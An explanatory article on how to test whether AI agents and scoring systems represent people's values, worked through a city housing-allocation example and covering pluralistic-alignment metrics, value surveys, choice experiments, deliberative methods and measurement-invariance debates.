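# Measuring Whether Automated Systems Represent Human Values

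## What it means for an automated system to represent people's values

Measuring whether an automated system represents human values means testing whether software that makes or shapes decisions about people reflects what those people consider important. The subject draws on several older fields. Political theorists have long asked what it takes for one person to represent another. Psychologists and survey researchers have developed ways to measure things that nobody can see directly, and computer scientists study how to make artificial intelligence (AI) act on human intentions, a problem they call alignment. The question has become practical because benefits offices, housing agencies and banks now let software do work that officials used to do, which makes them automated institutions. Some writers also argue that institutions served people partly because they needed them, and worry that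 automation may weaken that need.

Help for homeless people is one area where the change is under way. Los Angeles ranks people for scarce housing partly by their score on a 35-question survey, the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) found policymakers there open to AI tools that assist the people who match applicants with housing. In Britain, the charity Homeless Link won a grant to develop AI for case management, and three organisations are testing it, according to Housing Digital's *Homeless Link tests AI to ease admin burden* (2026).

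### A housing office in three stages

Suppose a city housing office has 500 flats to give out each year and 4,000 households on its waiting list. At first, caseworkers decide who gets a flat by interviewing applicants, reading files and arguing over the hard cases. Then the city adopts a scoring rule that gives five points for sleeping outdoors, three for a serious illness and one for each year on the list. The flats go to the applicants with the highest scores. Finally, the city replaces the rule with a language-model agent. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to the text it receives. An agent is a language model with access to tools, which let this one open files, rank applicants and send letters.

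Values enter at every stage, but in different places. Caseworkers bring them in when they use their discretion. In the homelessness services that *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models, emergency shelter is the default, and a caseworker can override it to move a household into transitional housing, which is scarcer and more stable. The decision to override is partly a judgement about whose need should count for more. With a scoring rule, somebody made that judgement earlier, when they set the points so that one applicant's nights outdoors count as much as another's five years of waiting. With the agent, the judgement is hardest to find because it lies somewhere between the model's training, the office's instructions and the way the model reads each file.

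Until 2020, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used the VI-SPDAT, which asked people in the middle of a housing crisis about self-harm, sexual behaviour and drug use. The county now uses administrative records to compute a risk score from 1 to 10, and a member of staff still decides whom to refer, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

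### Values, preferences, attitudes and norms

A value is something a person considers important and uses to judge actions and outcomes, and it lasts longer than a passing want. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, for whatever reason. An applicant called Dana has a preference if she would rather have a small flat near her daughter's school than a large one across town. If she explains that her daughter's education matters more to her than comfort, she has named a value. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as her dislike of the office's new website. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow whether they like it or not, such as a rule among her neighbours against using a cousin at city hall to jump the queue.

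Two people can have the same preference but different values. One housing applicant might choose a small flat because it is near a school, while another might choose it because it is cheap to heat. Software that had learned only from their choices would treat the two applicants alike, so it would misjudge one of them when a draughty flat next to the school became available.

Asking why someone prefers something is a good way to find the value behind the preference. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. Being vaccinated has instrumental value for her because of what it leads to, and asking further questions leads towards things she values intrinsically, for their own sake. Scholars disagree about what these intrinsic values are. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic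 Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) recounts that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out to define a fixed list of fundamental human values, while philosophers dispute whether there is one fundamental value or several, and whether people can trade every value off against every other.

### Resembling people and acting for them

"Represent" also has more than one meaning. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated four in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* gives a standard for judging representatives under three of them. The two meanings that matter most for software are descriptive and substantive representation. In descriptive representation, the representative resembles the people represented, and the standard is how accurate the resemblance is. In substantive representation, the representative acts on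 their behalf, and the standard is whether the outcomes serve their interests.

The housing agent could resemble the city's residents without serving them, or the reverse. Suppose it answers survey questions about housing just as residents do, but puts applicants in a nearly random order because it reads long files badly. The old scoring rule has no opinions to compare with theirs, yet it might get the families in most danger into flats quickly. Most tests of language models check resemblance, since comparing answers is easy. The results are evidence of how the agent will act only if its decisions are consistent with its answers, which someone has to check separately. Still, resemblance may be a necessary first step for some jobs. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) argues that an AI agent standing in for a citizen must represent that citizen's preferences accurately enough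 before it can extend their participation.

People have long disagreed about what it means to act for someone. In the older edition of its entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts delegates, who follow the expressed preferences of the people they represent, with trustees, who follow their own understanding of the best thing to do. If Dana asks for a flat in a building that the office knows to be damp, a delegate offers it to her, while a trustee offers her something else. An office that wants its agent to "act for applicants" has to say whether the agent should be a delegate or a trustee.

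Pitkin's other two meanings are formalistic and symbolic representation. Formalistic representation concerns how a representative gets the position and how the people represented can hold the representative to account. Symbolic representation depends on whether those people accept the representative. An agent could do well on resemblance and outcomes and still fail to represent applicants in these senses, for example if they cannot challenge it. The encyclopedia's newer edition also lists "something that is left out" among the parts of any case of representation. In the housing office, this would include people who never applied because they did not know they could.

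### Measuring something that nobody can see

Nobody can observe a value or a need for housing the way they can observe a person's height. Social scientists call such a thing a construct and measure it through indicators, which are observable facts that they take to be connected with it, such as survey answers or hospital visits. The central argument of *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) is that many harms from software come from a mismatch between the construct and whatever stands in for it.

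A measure needs to be checked for reliability and construct validity. Reliability is whether similar inputs, perhaps at different times, give similar results. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the thing it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide the evidence for it into seven aspects. Some are simple, such as whether the results look plausible at all. Others take more work, such as whether the measure agrees with well-tested measures of the same construct, whether it accidentally captures a different construct, and how its use affects people.

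The cost of health care is a reliable but invalid measure of how much care patients need. Many American programmes for patients with complex illnesses select those with the greatest care needs, and some of their models use cost to indicate need. Cost is reliable because anyone who adds up the same bills gets the same total. But a patient's bills depend on access to care as well as on illness, and running the model again does not correct for that. Jacobs and Wallach discuss an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different costs, and that in one model only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

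Housing scores can have the same problem. Allegheny County's older score combined predictions of three events: a stay in a mental health ward, a jail booking, and four or more emergency-room visits within a year. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) reports how well that score also identified people who would become homeless again. It uses AUC, which here is the chance that the score ranks a random person who later became homeless above a random person who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5. The old score's AUC was 0.73 for jail bookings, which is fair, but 0.54 for future homelessness, which is close to useless. The county then made homelessness half of the score, and the AUC for homelessness rose to 0.68. Changing the definition of "need" also affected who gets housed. Women's share of the single adults with the top score fell from 30% to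 23%, because men in the data faced a higher risk of homelessness.

Language models can fail at the earlier step, reliability. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two small models each rank real households in St. Louis by vulnerability twice, using the same questionnaires. The correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Part of this inconsistency may come from the method, since each run compared only about 40% of the possible pairs of households. The models are also far weaker than those of late 2026. The check is still worth repeating on any newer model, because a ranking that changes from run to run cannot represent anybody's values very well.

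A questionnaire that works on people may not work on a model. Psychologists often include a statement together with its reverse, and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports results from Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People's scores on the statements and their reverses had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. For the models, the correlations were 0.61 to 0.81. Models that scored higher on a statement also tended to score higher on its opposite, which looks more like a habit of agreeing than a value.

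### Writing a claim that someone can test

No evidence could refute the statement "Our agent reflects the values of the city." To make it testable, the housing office has to specify four things.

1. The system, and the layer of it. This could be the bare language model, the model with the office's instructions, or the final decisions after a caseworker has reviewed them. A result for one layer does not carry over to the next.
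2. The people whose values count. These people, and the data that stand for them, are the human reference.
3. The domain. The order in which households get flats is one domain and the rules on eviction are another.
4. The kind of match, which could be a match with the range of people's views, with one stated view, or with how common each view is.

The office might then write, "On 40 questions about who should get a flat first, the model, with our instructions and before staff review, picks each answer about as often as households on the waiting list do." Someone could test that claim and show it to be false. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) would also have the office report how it collected answers from people and from the model, which metric it used, and how many people each subgroup figure is based on.

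An experiment with loan applications shows why the layer matters. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) gave five language models the same 600 applications from an old German data set. The models' accuracy was poor and fairly similar, between 44% and 54%, but one model rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and another rated 68%. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have judged two nearly opposite lending policies to be much the same.

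The human reference is probably the easiest part to leave vague. Suppose half of all adults in the city want long-time residents to come first, but only a fifth of the households on the waiting list agree (both figures are invented). No single set of answers can match both groups. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three sorts of reference: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup such as people over 65. A good match with a whole population can hide large errors for groups within it, but smaller groups are more informative only if enough of their members answered. The office can use statistics to help set the sample size, but not to decide whether the system should match taxpayers, applicants or people sleeping outdoors.

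### Three kinds of match

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed three ways a system can fairly represent people who disagree, and Wu and Bodhwani later identified the evidence each one needs. The differences show up when a housing office asks, "Who should get the next free flat?" In an invented survey of people on the waiting list, 45% say the household in most danger, 35% the one that has waited longest, 15% the one with the longest ties to the city, and 5% want a lottery.

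Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Suppose the city council asks the agent for a briefing, and the agent lists danger, waiting time, local ties, the highest bid and alphabetical order. Its coverage is 3/4, because it found three of the four views that people hold. Its validity is 3/5, because only three of the five views it listed have any support. Wu and Bodhwani want both numbers, because a system could otherwise raise its coverage just by listing more positions. Neither number depends on the percentages, so the lottery counts as much as the most common view.

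Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective faithfully. Suppose a housing office tells an agent to rank households as the tenants' association would, with waiting time first. One household has waited six years in a crowded flat, and another has waited one year and sleeps in a car. A faithful agent puts the six-year household first, even if it would do the opposite without the instruction. But a changed ranking doesn't prove that the agent is faithful, because it may be partly following a stereotype. For example, it might also mark down newcomers because it associates tenants' associations with that attitude. To check, evaluators can give the same cases to members of the association and compare their answers with the agent's.

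Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people do. Wu and Bodhwani write it as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the group whose views count. P_M is the probability that the model gives the answer, and P_H is the share of people in the group who give it. If the office asks the agent the question 1,000 times and gets "most danger" 900 times and "longest wait" 100 times, the match is poor, since the survey shares were 45% and 35%. Shares of 45%, 35%, 20% and 0% would come very close by most distance formulas, yet the agent would have wiped out the lottery, which one household in twenty wants.

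These are different tests, and passing one is little evidence of passing the others. Not every task requires all of them. Distributional matching suits an agent that estimates public opinion, but it would be a poor way to allocate flats. An agent that picked its rule at random, with 45% odds for one and 35% for another, would treat identical applicants differently from one day to the next. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Research on these tests is also uneven. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 works by kind of match and by human reference, with separate entries for works that tested several combinations. Only 4 of the 38 entries concerned the range of views, and none of those checked the range for a particular country or subgroup.

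### Why a faithful match does not settle what to do

Suppose the office now asks residents whether immigrant households should be eligible for flats at all, and 60% say no (again an invented figure). A model with a perfect distributional match would output "no" about 60 times in 100. It would not follow that the office should turn immigrants away. That conclusion needs another premise, for instance that a public body should do whatever most residents want, and neither a survey nor a test of a model can establish it.

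The premise has some merit. Residents pay for the flats, and an office that overrules them replaces their judgement with that of its staff or an unelected software company. But without any limit, the premise would let a majority vote a minority out of every public service, which anti-discrimination laws exist largely to prevent. The residents' values are also not entirely clear. Many of the 60% may value equal treatment and still dislike the idea of immigrants getting flats, in which case a system that copies their dislike goes against a value they hold.

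Sorensen and colleagues point out that under proportional matching, the more common an opinion is, the more often the model repeats it, even if the opinion is harmful. They suggest that one might limit the model to reasonable answers. This seems sensible, but someone still has to make the moral choice of what counts as reasonable.

Matching an institution's own past decisions raises the same difficulty. In the German loan data, Weller and Barkett estimated how heavily past lending decisions had depended on each fact about an applicant. Marital status and sex together had a weight of 0.16 and being a foreign worker had 0.13, not far from the 0.17 for time in a job. A model that matched those decisions almost perfectly might be reproducing discrimination. Weller and Barkett therefore use the measurement both to help align a model with a past policy that is legitimate and to show people what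 a contested policy was so they can examine it.

Wu and Bodhwani draw a similar line between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it. The housing agent can do both, but under different standards. When it reports public opinion to the council, it should give the 60% figure accurately, even if the figure is unwelcome. When it ranks applicants, it should follow an eligibility rule that someone has the authority to set and must defend. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes about values should be conducted openly as such, because the people affected have a harder time joining in once the disputed choices are built into the mathematics. For the office, this would mean that the council votes publicly on who is eligible, rather than the rule being set in agent instructions that applicants never see.

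## Finding out what people value

Once the housing office has decided whose values count, it needs data on what those people value. It could survey them about life in general, ask them to choose between imaginary applicants, have them rate the agent's answers, or bring some of them together to debate. These methods produce different kinds of information. For example, a general survey might show that residents care a great deal about security, but not whether they would house a family in danger ahead of one that has waited six years.

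### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey (WVS) has gathered the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981 (Policy Institute at King's, *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*). Research teams in each country ask a sample of adults more than 200 questions, such as how important religion is in their lives and whom they would rather not have as neighbours. The eighth round began in 2024, and national teams may add up to 40 questions of their own (World Values Survey, 2025). Many questions stay the same from round to round, so the survey is good for comparing countries and decades.

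The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to map the world's cultures on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religion, national pride and deference to authority, up to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in decisions. Russia is near the survival end, and Sweden is furthest towards self-expression. Inglehart and Welzel found the axes by factor analysis, a technique for reducing many answers that vary together to a few dimensions. The two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicators. Both later suggested that a single dimension might be enough, so the number of axes is partly the analyst's choice.

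Each point on the map is a national average. If half of a country were devout and the other half secular, its point would fall between the two groups. A language model whose answers landed there would match the national average but reflect the values of almost nobody in the country.

### Schwartz's ten basic values

Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires measure how individuals prioritise ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). He arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and security, tend to go together, while opposite values, such as benevolence and power, tend to conflict.

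In the older of Shalom Schwartz's two main questionnaires, people rate 57 items from −1, "opposed to my values", to 7, "of supreme importance". It takes about 12 minutes, and many people don't finish it. In the newer one, people read 40 short portraits of other people and rate how much each person is like them. This is easier because they don't have to think about abstract nouns.

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so researchers usually centre each person's scores on that person's own mean:

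centred score = average rating for one value − average of all the person's ratings

Suppose Dana's ratings average 5.5 for security and 5.0 overall on a six-point scale, while another applicant, Luis, averages 4.5 for security and 3.0 overall. Dana's raw score for security is higher, but subtracting each person's overall average gives centred scores of +0.5 for her and +1.5 for him, so security stands out more among his priorities than among hers. However, if Dana really does care more than Luis about everything, the centred scores no longer show it.

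A housing office could use Schwartz's scales to find out whether its staff and applicants have the same broad priorities. It could not use them to decide who gets a flat, because two people who both put universalism first can still disagree about whether danger or waiting time should count for more.

### Weighting and sampling error

No survey sample matches the population perfectly. Suppose that half of a city's adults rent their homes, but only 480 of the 1,200 people who answer a survey are renters. Researchers usually correct for this by weighting each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each renter gets a weight of 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, and each owner gets 0.50/0.60 = 0.83. If 70% of the renters and 40% of the owners want households in danger to come first, the unweighted result is 52% and the weighted result is 55%.

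Weighting works only if the renters who answered resemble those who did not. It also cannot account for people who had no chance to take part. WVS interviewers mainly visit people at home, as WVS Indonesia explains, so they would miss anyone sleeping outdoors. This omission makes little difference to a national average, but a housing office using the same method would miss some of the people with the most at stake.

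Unequal weights also make a sample less precise. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example this gives 1,200²/1,250 = 1,152, equivalent to having 48 fewer respondents. Interviewing people in clusters, such as several on one street, usually reduces precision more. The WVS sampling rules in the catalogue of the IHSN, a network that archives household surveys, strongly recommend larger samples for this reason.

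Even a sample with no bias differs from the population by luck. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who give an answer and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest when p is one half. The European Values Study (2023), a sister project of the WVS, agreed with it that when the two split a national sample, each half should have at least 1,200 people. With n = 1,200, the margin is 2.8 points either way, which is good enough for most purposes.

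A sample of 1,200 is too small to measure the views of a small minority precisely. A group that makes up 4% of the population would supply about 48 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way. If 30 of the 48 wanted danger to come first, the true share in the group could plausibly be from 49% to 76%, so the office could not tell an even split from a large majority.

A bigger sample helps less than one might expect, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. *TRACKING THE PULSE OF THE PEOPLE* describes a WVS sample in South Africa roughly three times the usual size, which brought the national margin below 2 points. If the office tripled its sample from 1,200 to 3,600, a 4% minority would still supply only 144 respondents, for a margin of 8 points within that group. A 5-point margin would require about 384 members of the minority,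 and so about 9,600 respondents in all. It would be much cheaper to interview extra members of the minority, then give them smaller weights in the citywide result.

### Choosing between described cases

In a choice experiment, people pick between described cases whose features vary at random. For example, a city resident might see two cards, one describing a couple who have waited six years in a crowded flat and the other a man who has waited one year and sleeps outdoors. The resident picks who should get the next flat, then repeats this for nine more pairs. Because the features vary independently, an analyst can estimate how much each one changes the chance that people pick a household.

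The results show trade-offs that a general survey cannot. Suppose, in another invented example, that residents split evenly between a household that sleeps outdoors and has waited one year and an otherwise similar household that sleeps indoors and has waited nine. They treat sleeping outdoors as equal to about eight years of waiting, while the office's old scoring rule treated it as equal to only five.

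Some organisations already use this kind of evidence to decide how to spend money. *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology* (Wein, 2026) describes how the research group IDinsight worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to learn how people weigh health programmes against programmes that raise incomes. GiveWell uses the answers in the models that inform its budgets. Wein writes for IDinsight and gives no figures for how much the budgets changed, but the case shows that an institution can connect people's trade-offs directly to its decisions.

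The main weakness is that people can only trade off the features on the cards. If the designer leaves out disability, the results won't show that anyone cares about it. The households are also imaginary, so respondents lose nothing by choosing one over another.

### Rating the answers of AI models

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that these judgements usually come from a small group of paid contractors, who follow instructions from an even smaller group of company staff. It is hard to say whose values the judgements represent.

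Two public data sets draw on a broader range of people. For PRISM, released in 2024, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored their answers. They also filled in a survey about themselves, so researchers can link ratings to the people who gave them. Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, has almost 200,000 comparisons of model answers made by people in five countries.

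Ratings like these suit questions about how the housing agent should talk to applicants, such as whether a refusal letter should apologise. They are a poor guide to who should get a flat, because a person might prefer an answer for being polite, short or correct, and the score does not show which. Some people are also still left out. Wein notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had relied mainly on a poll of Americans for public views on its models' principles, and that its later study of 81,000 people covered only existing users. AI systems can also affect people who have no internet connection and have never rated one.

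### Deliberation

Surveys and ratings record what people think on the spot, while deliberation shows what they think after hearing evidence and one another's reasons. Organisers of a citizens' assembly invite people at random, then draw lots among those who accept so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. The members question experts and people with a stake in the issue, talk in small groups and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18, which had 99 citizens and a chair, recommended loosening the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

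An assembly would suit a contested rule, such as whether long-standing ties to the city should count at all. It would estimate percentages poorly, since a group of 100 would have about four members from a 4% minority. Its members also stop being typical residents as they learn. An office that uses their conclusions as its human reference is matching what an informed public might think, which could be quite different from what the public thinks now.

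Klingefjord and colleagues tried a faster kind of deliberation online, with 500 Americans who matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation. The researchers count a criterion for making choices as a value only if it is more than a means to some other goal.

The process had three steps:

1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about a hard question, such as how an AI should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked what they had paid attention to in similar choices of their own. It then wrote a "values card", a title with a short list of things to attend to. One participant's criterion was whether the AI could help the girl find people with more life experience. In all, 97% of participants arrived at a card.
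2. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. "Wiser" here means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.
3. The resulting network, the "moral graph", had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used for web pages. A value scores well if arrows lead to it, especially from values that score well themselves.

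In the abortion case, women who had considered an abortion or had one most often named a value called "Informed Autonomy". As more judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method brings out expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

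About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. This is decent evidence that people would accept the method, but weaker evidence that the graph is accurate, because GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by showing half of the participants a story in which the change goes the other way. If participants approved of that too, it would suggest that the arrows reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than people's values.

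### Preferences, free text or reasons

Researchers also disagree about what form the results should take. Choice experiments and ratings yield preference orderings. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, explains that these appeal to engineers because, under certain conditions, they can be converted into numbers that software can maximise. If anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and their preferences meet a few similar conditions, they can be described as giving every outcome a number, called its utility, and choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

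*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist" and disputes its assumption that preferences adequately represent values. A brief from the IEAI (2026), a research institute in Munich, says that most widely used AI systems depend on that assumption, openly or not. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current training methods for treating people's preferences as if they were all alike and never changed.

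*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for an alternative. It argues that an ordering mixes values with everything else that affects a choice, including addiction, fashion and pressure from other people, and that an ordering also leaves out reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste in the data, even though each group has arguments that the other could answer.

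Free text, such as a written list of principles for a model, can include reasons but does not have to. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI told to "be helpful" and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could give the answers, explain the ideas behind them, or refuse, and the instruction does not specify which is helpful. People can also write political slogans that may reflect their allegiances more than their values.

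*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", which are structured records of what people value and why. These models limit what counts as a value without dictating which values people should have, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence. A model might require that a value be more than a means to something else, that it come from real situations, or that any replacement for it fix some error or omission. The paper's main worked example is the moral graph, whose three authors also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*.

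For Dana, the three forms might look like this:

- **Preference ordering:** small flat near the school > large flat across town.
- **Free text:** "Family comes first."
- **Thick model:** when choosing a home, Dana looks for one from which her daughter can walk to school, because she wants her daughter to keep the teachers who know her.

Edelman and colleagues believe that thin records do the most damage when information passes between institutions. In their social media example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system measures only engagement, the company counts daily active users and investors see quarterly revenue. The revenue figures don't show whether the user connected with a friend or spent the evening scrolling compulsively. The housing office could similarly count a damp flat far from the school as a success if the agent recorded accepted offers, managers counted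 flats filled and the council looked only at the cost per placement.

The picture is illustrative and not based on measurement, and Edelman and colleagues note that real institutions do not form such a neat ladder. It also treats two problems as one. A company may lose track of what its users want, or it may know and choose revenue instead. Better records would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

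Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, have few implementations, and need collaboration across several disciplines. By contrast, school admissions and kidney exchanges already use preference data.

Russell would also say that the critics take "preference" too narrowly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), preferences "cover everything you might care about", which would include Dana's hopes for her daughter. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes Russell as calling "putting in values" a mistake, because getting them right is so hard and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. Russell would rather have machines predict which life each person would prefer while staying unsure of their predictions.

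This answers part of the objection. If Dana ranked every possible flat, including a draughty one next to the school, her ranking would differ from that of someone who only wanted low heating bills. But nobody can rank every possible flat, and Edelman and colleagues argue that choosing which few comparisons to ask about already requires some theory of what people value. Russell's worry applies to them too, since someone has to decide what counts as a value. A crude filter against instrumental criteria would remove low rent, which may be what a poor applicant needs most. The office can reduce both risks with little effort by recording people's reasons along with their choices.

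### Which instrument for which purpose

The right instrument depends on what the office wants to find out.

| What the office wants to know | Instrument | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How the country's outlook compares with others or has changed | World Values Survey | Few questions about housing, and small minorities are hard to see |
| Whether staff and applicants have the same broad priorities | Schwartz's scales | Broad priorities do not decide individual cases |
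| How many years of waiting should equal sleeping outdoors | Choice experiment | People can weigh only the features on the cards |
| How the agent should word its letters and answers | Ratings of AI answers | A score does not show the reason for it |
| Whether local ties should count at all | Citizens' assembly | Slow, and too small for reliable percentages |
| What people care about behind their slogans | Moral graph | The interviewing model may shape the answers |

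An office that can afford only two of these methods should probably first hold an assembly to decide which features of a household ought to count, then run a choice experiment to find out how much each should count. If the experiment came first, the designer of its cards would have chosen the features alone.

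## The limits of value surveys

A person's answer to a survey question depends on their values, but also on how they understand the question and use the scale, whom they compare themselves with, who might be listening, and whether they had an opinion before anyone asked. Surveying more people does not correct these distortions, because a larger sample reduces only random error. If the housing office uses distorted answers as its human reference, an agent that matches them perfectly will reproduce the distortion.

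### When equal values produce unequal scores

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The usual test, which Sokolov (2021), in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, explains for political scientists, treats each answer as a sum:

y = υ + λη + ε

Here y is the answer and η is the person's position on the hidden value. The loading, λ, is how much the answer rises when the hidden value rises by one. The intercept, υ, is the expected answer from someone whose hidden value is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. A question can have a different loading and intercept in each country.

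Configural invariance requires only that the same questions go with the same value in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and it lets researchers compare how closely the value is related to other things, such as income, across countries. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and on the standard view, researchers can compare countries' averages only if it holds.

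Suppose people in two countries care equally about helping strangers, and both countries average 4 on the hidden scale. A survey question about it has a loading of 1 in both, but its intercept is 2 in country A and 3 in country B, perhaps because the translation sounds milder there. The average answers are 2 + 4 = 6 in A and 3 + 4 = 7 in B, so B looks more generous. Unequal loadings are worse because the size of the false gap then depends on how much people care. If both intercepts are 2 but B's loading is only 0.5, the average answers are 6 in A and 4 in B. If both countries then rise to 6 on the hidden scale, the averages become 8 and 5, so the gap grows although the countries are still equal.

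To test for invariance, researchers fit the model repeatedly, each time forcing more of these numbers to be equal across groups, and measure how much worse it fits. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is very good. Many researchers conclude that the test has failed if the CFI drops by more than 0.01 and a second index changes similarly. Sokolov warns that this rule comes from simulations with two groups and may be too strict for dozens of countries. The same test works within a city, so the housing office could use it to compare the English and Spanish versions of its questionnaire.

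### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Researchers have long doubted whether the WVS passes such tests. Seminar slides from LCSR (2015), a Russian social research laboratory, list problems that scholars had found since 1998. Much of the recent argument is about "emancipative values", Welzel's updated version of the self-expression axis on the cultural map. His index combines twelve questions about personal autonomy, gender equality, private choices and people's voice in public affairs.

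In 2016, the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods reported that the index fitted poorly and was not invariant. They could not get a model of all 98 countries to converge, so their results for the index covered four groups of countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls having the same problem in an earlier attempt.

Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values* extended the test in 2018 to all ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world. The index failed even the requirement that it have the same structure in every zone. To get the models to run, Sokolov had to leave out the question about protecting freedom of speech in five zones and the one about giving men priority for scarce jobs in three.

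Only the part about private choices, which asks whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified, had answers that were related to one another everywhere. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.911 with equal loadings but 0.557 with equal intercepts, so it failed the strict test badly. It passed a newer test that allows small differences between zones, mostly within about 0.2 either way. Among individual countries, the worst fits in two survey rounds were all in Muslim-majority countries, where views on homosexuality were less closely related to views on divorce and abortion.

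Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reject the test itself. It assumes that a hidden value causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. They think the answers instead make up the value, as someone's beer, wine and spirits make up their alcohol consumption. Adding up the drinks makes sense even if heavy beer drinkers don't drink much wine. Welzel and Inglehart also argue that these indices describe cultures rather than individuals, and that the right check is whether national scores are related to the things theory predicts. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that scholars dismiss measures that are strongly related to those things because the answers don't correlate with each other.

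In 2021, Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues also argued that a country may fail the test because its average is close to one end of the survey scale, even though its people understand the question as everyone else does. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert defend this argument in *Against the Mainstream* (2023). An average near the end of a scale limits how much the answers can vary. On a scale from 1 to 10, a country with an average of 5.5 can have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) as high as 4.5, but a country with an average of 1.5 can reach only about 2.1. When nearly everyone gives the lowest answer, there is little variation for the test to analyze.

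Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel's side gives too little reason to think that answers make up values. They add that versions of the test designed for ordered answer options can handle answers bunched at one end of the scale. Their most serious objection is that checking scores against other facts already assumes that the scores are comparable. Suppose people in rich countries tend to give higher answers for reasons unrelated to their values. The scores will then correlate with wealth, as theory predicts, and this bias will make the measure look valid. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, support this point with simulations and the WVS questions on private choices.

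The dispute is partly about how much the corrections change in practice. For the questions on private choices, Sokolov compared countries' plain averages with corrected scores. The correlations were between 0.905 and 0.935 in three survey rounds and 0.817 in the worst round, so the rankings were similar but not the same. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, made a larger comparison using data from 546,954 respondents to the European Social Survey in 39 countries. Plain averages of three questions about trust in other people had correlations of at least 0.994 with the corrected scores. For political trust, the correlation was at least 0.98 between countries but 0.79 over time in Belgium.

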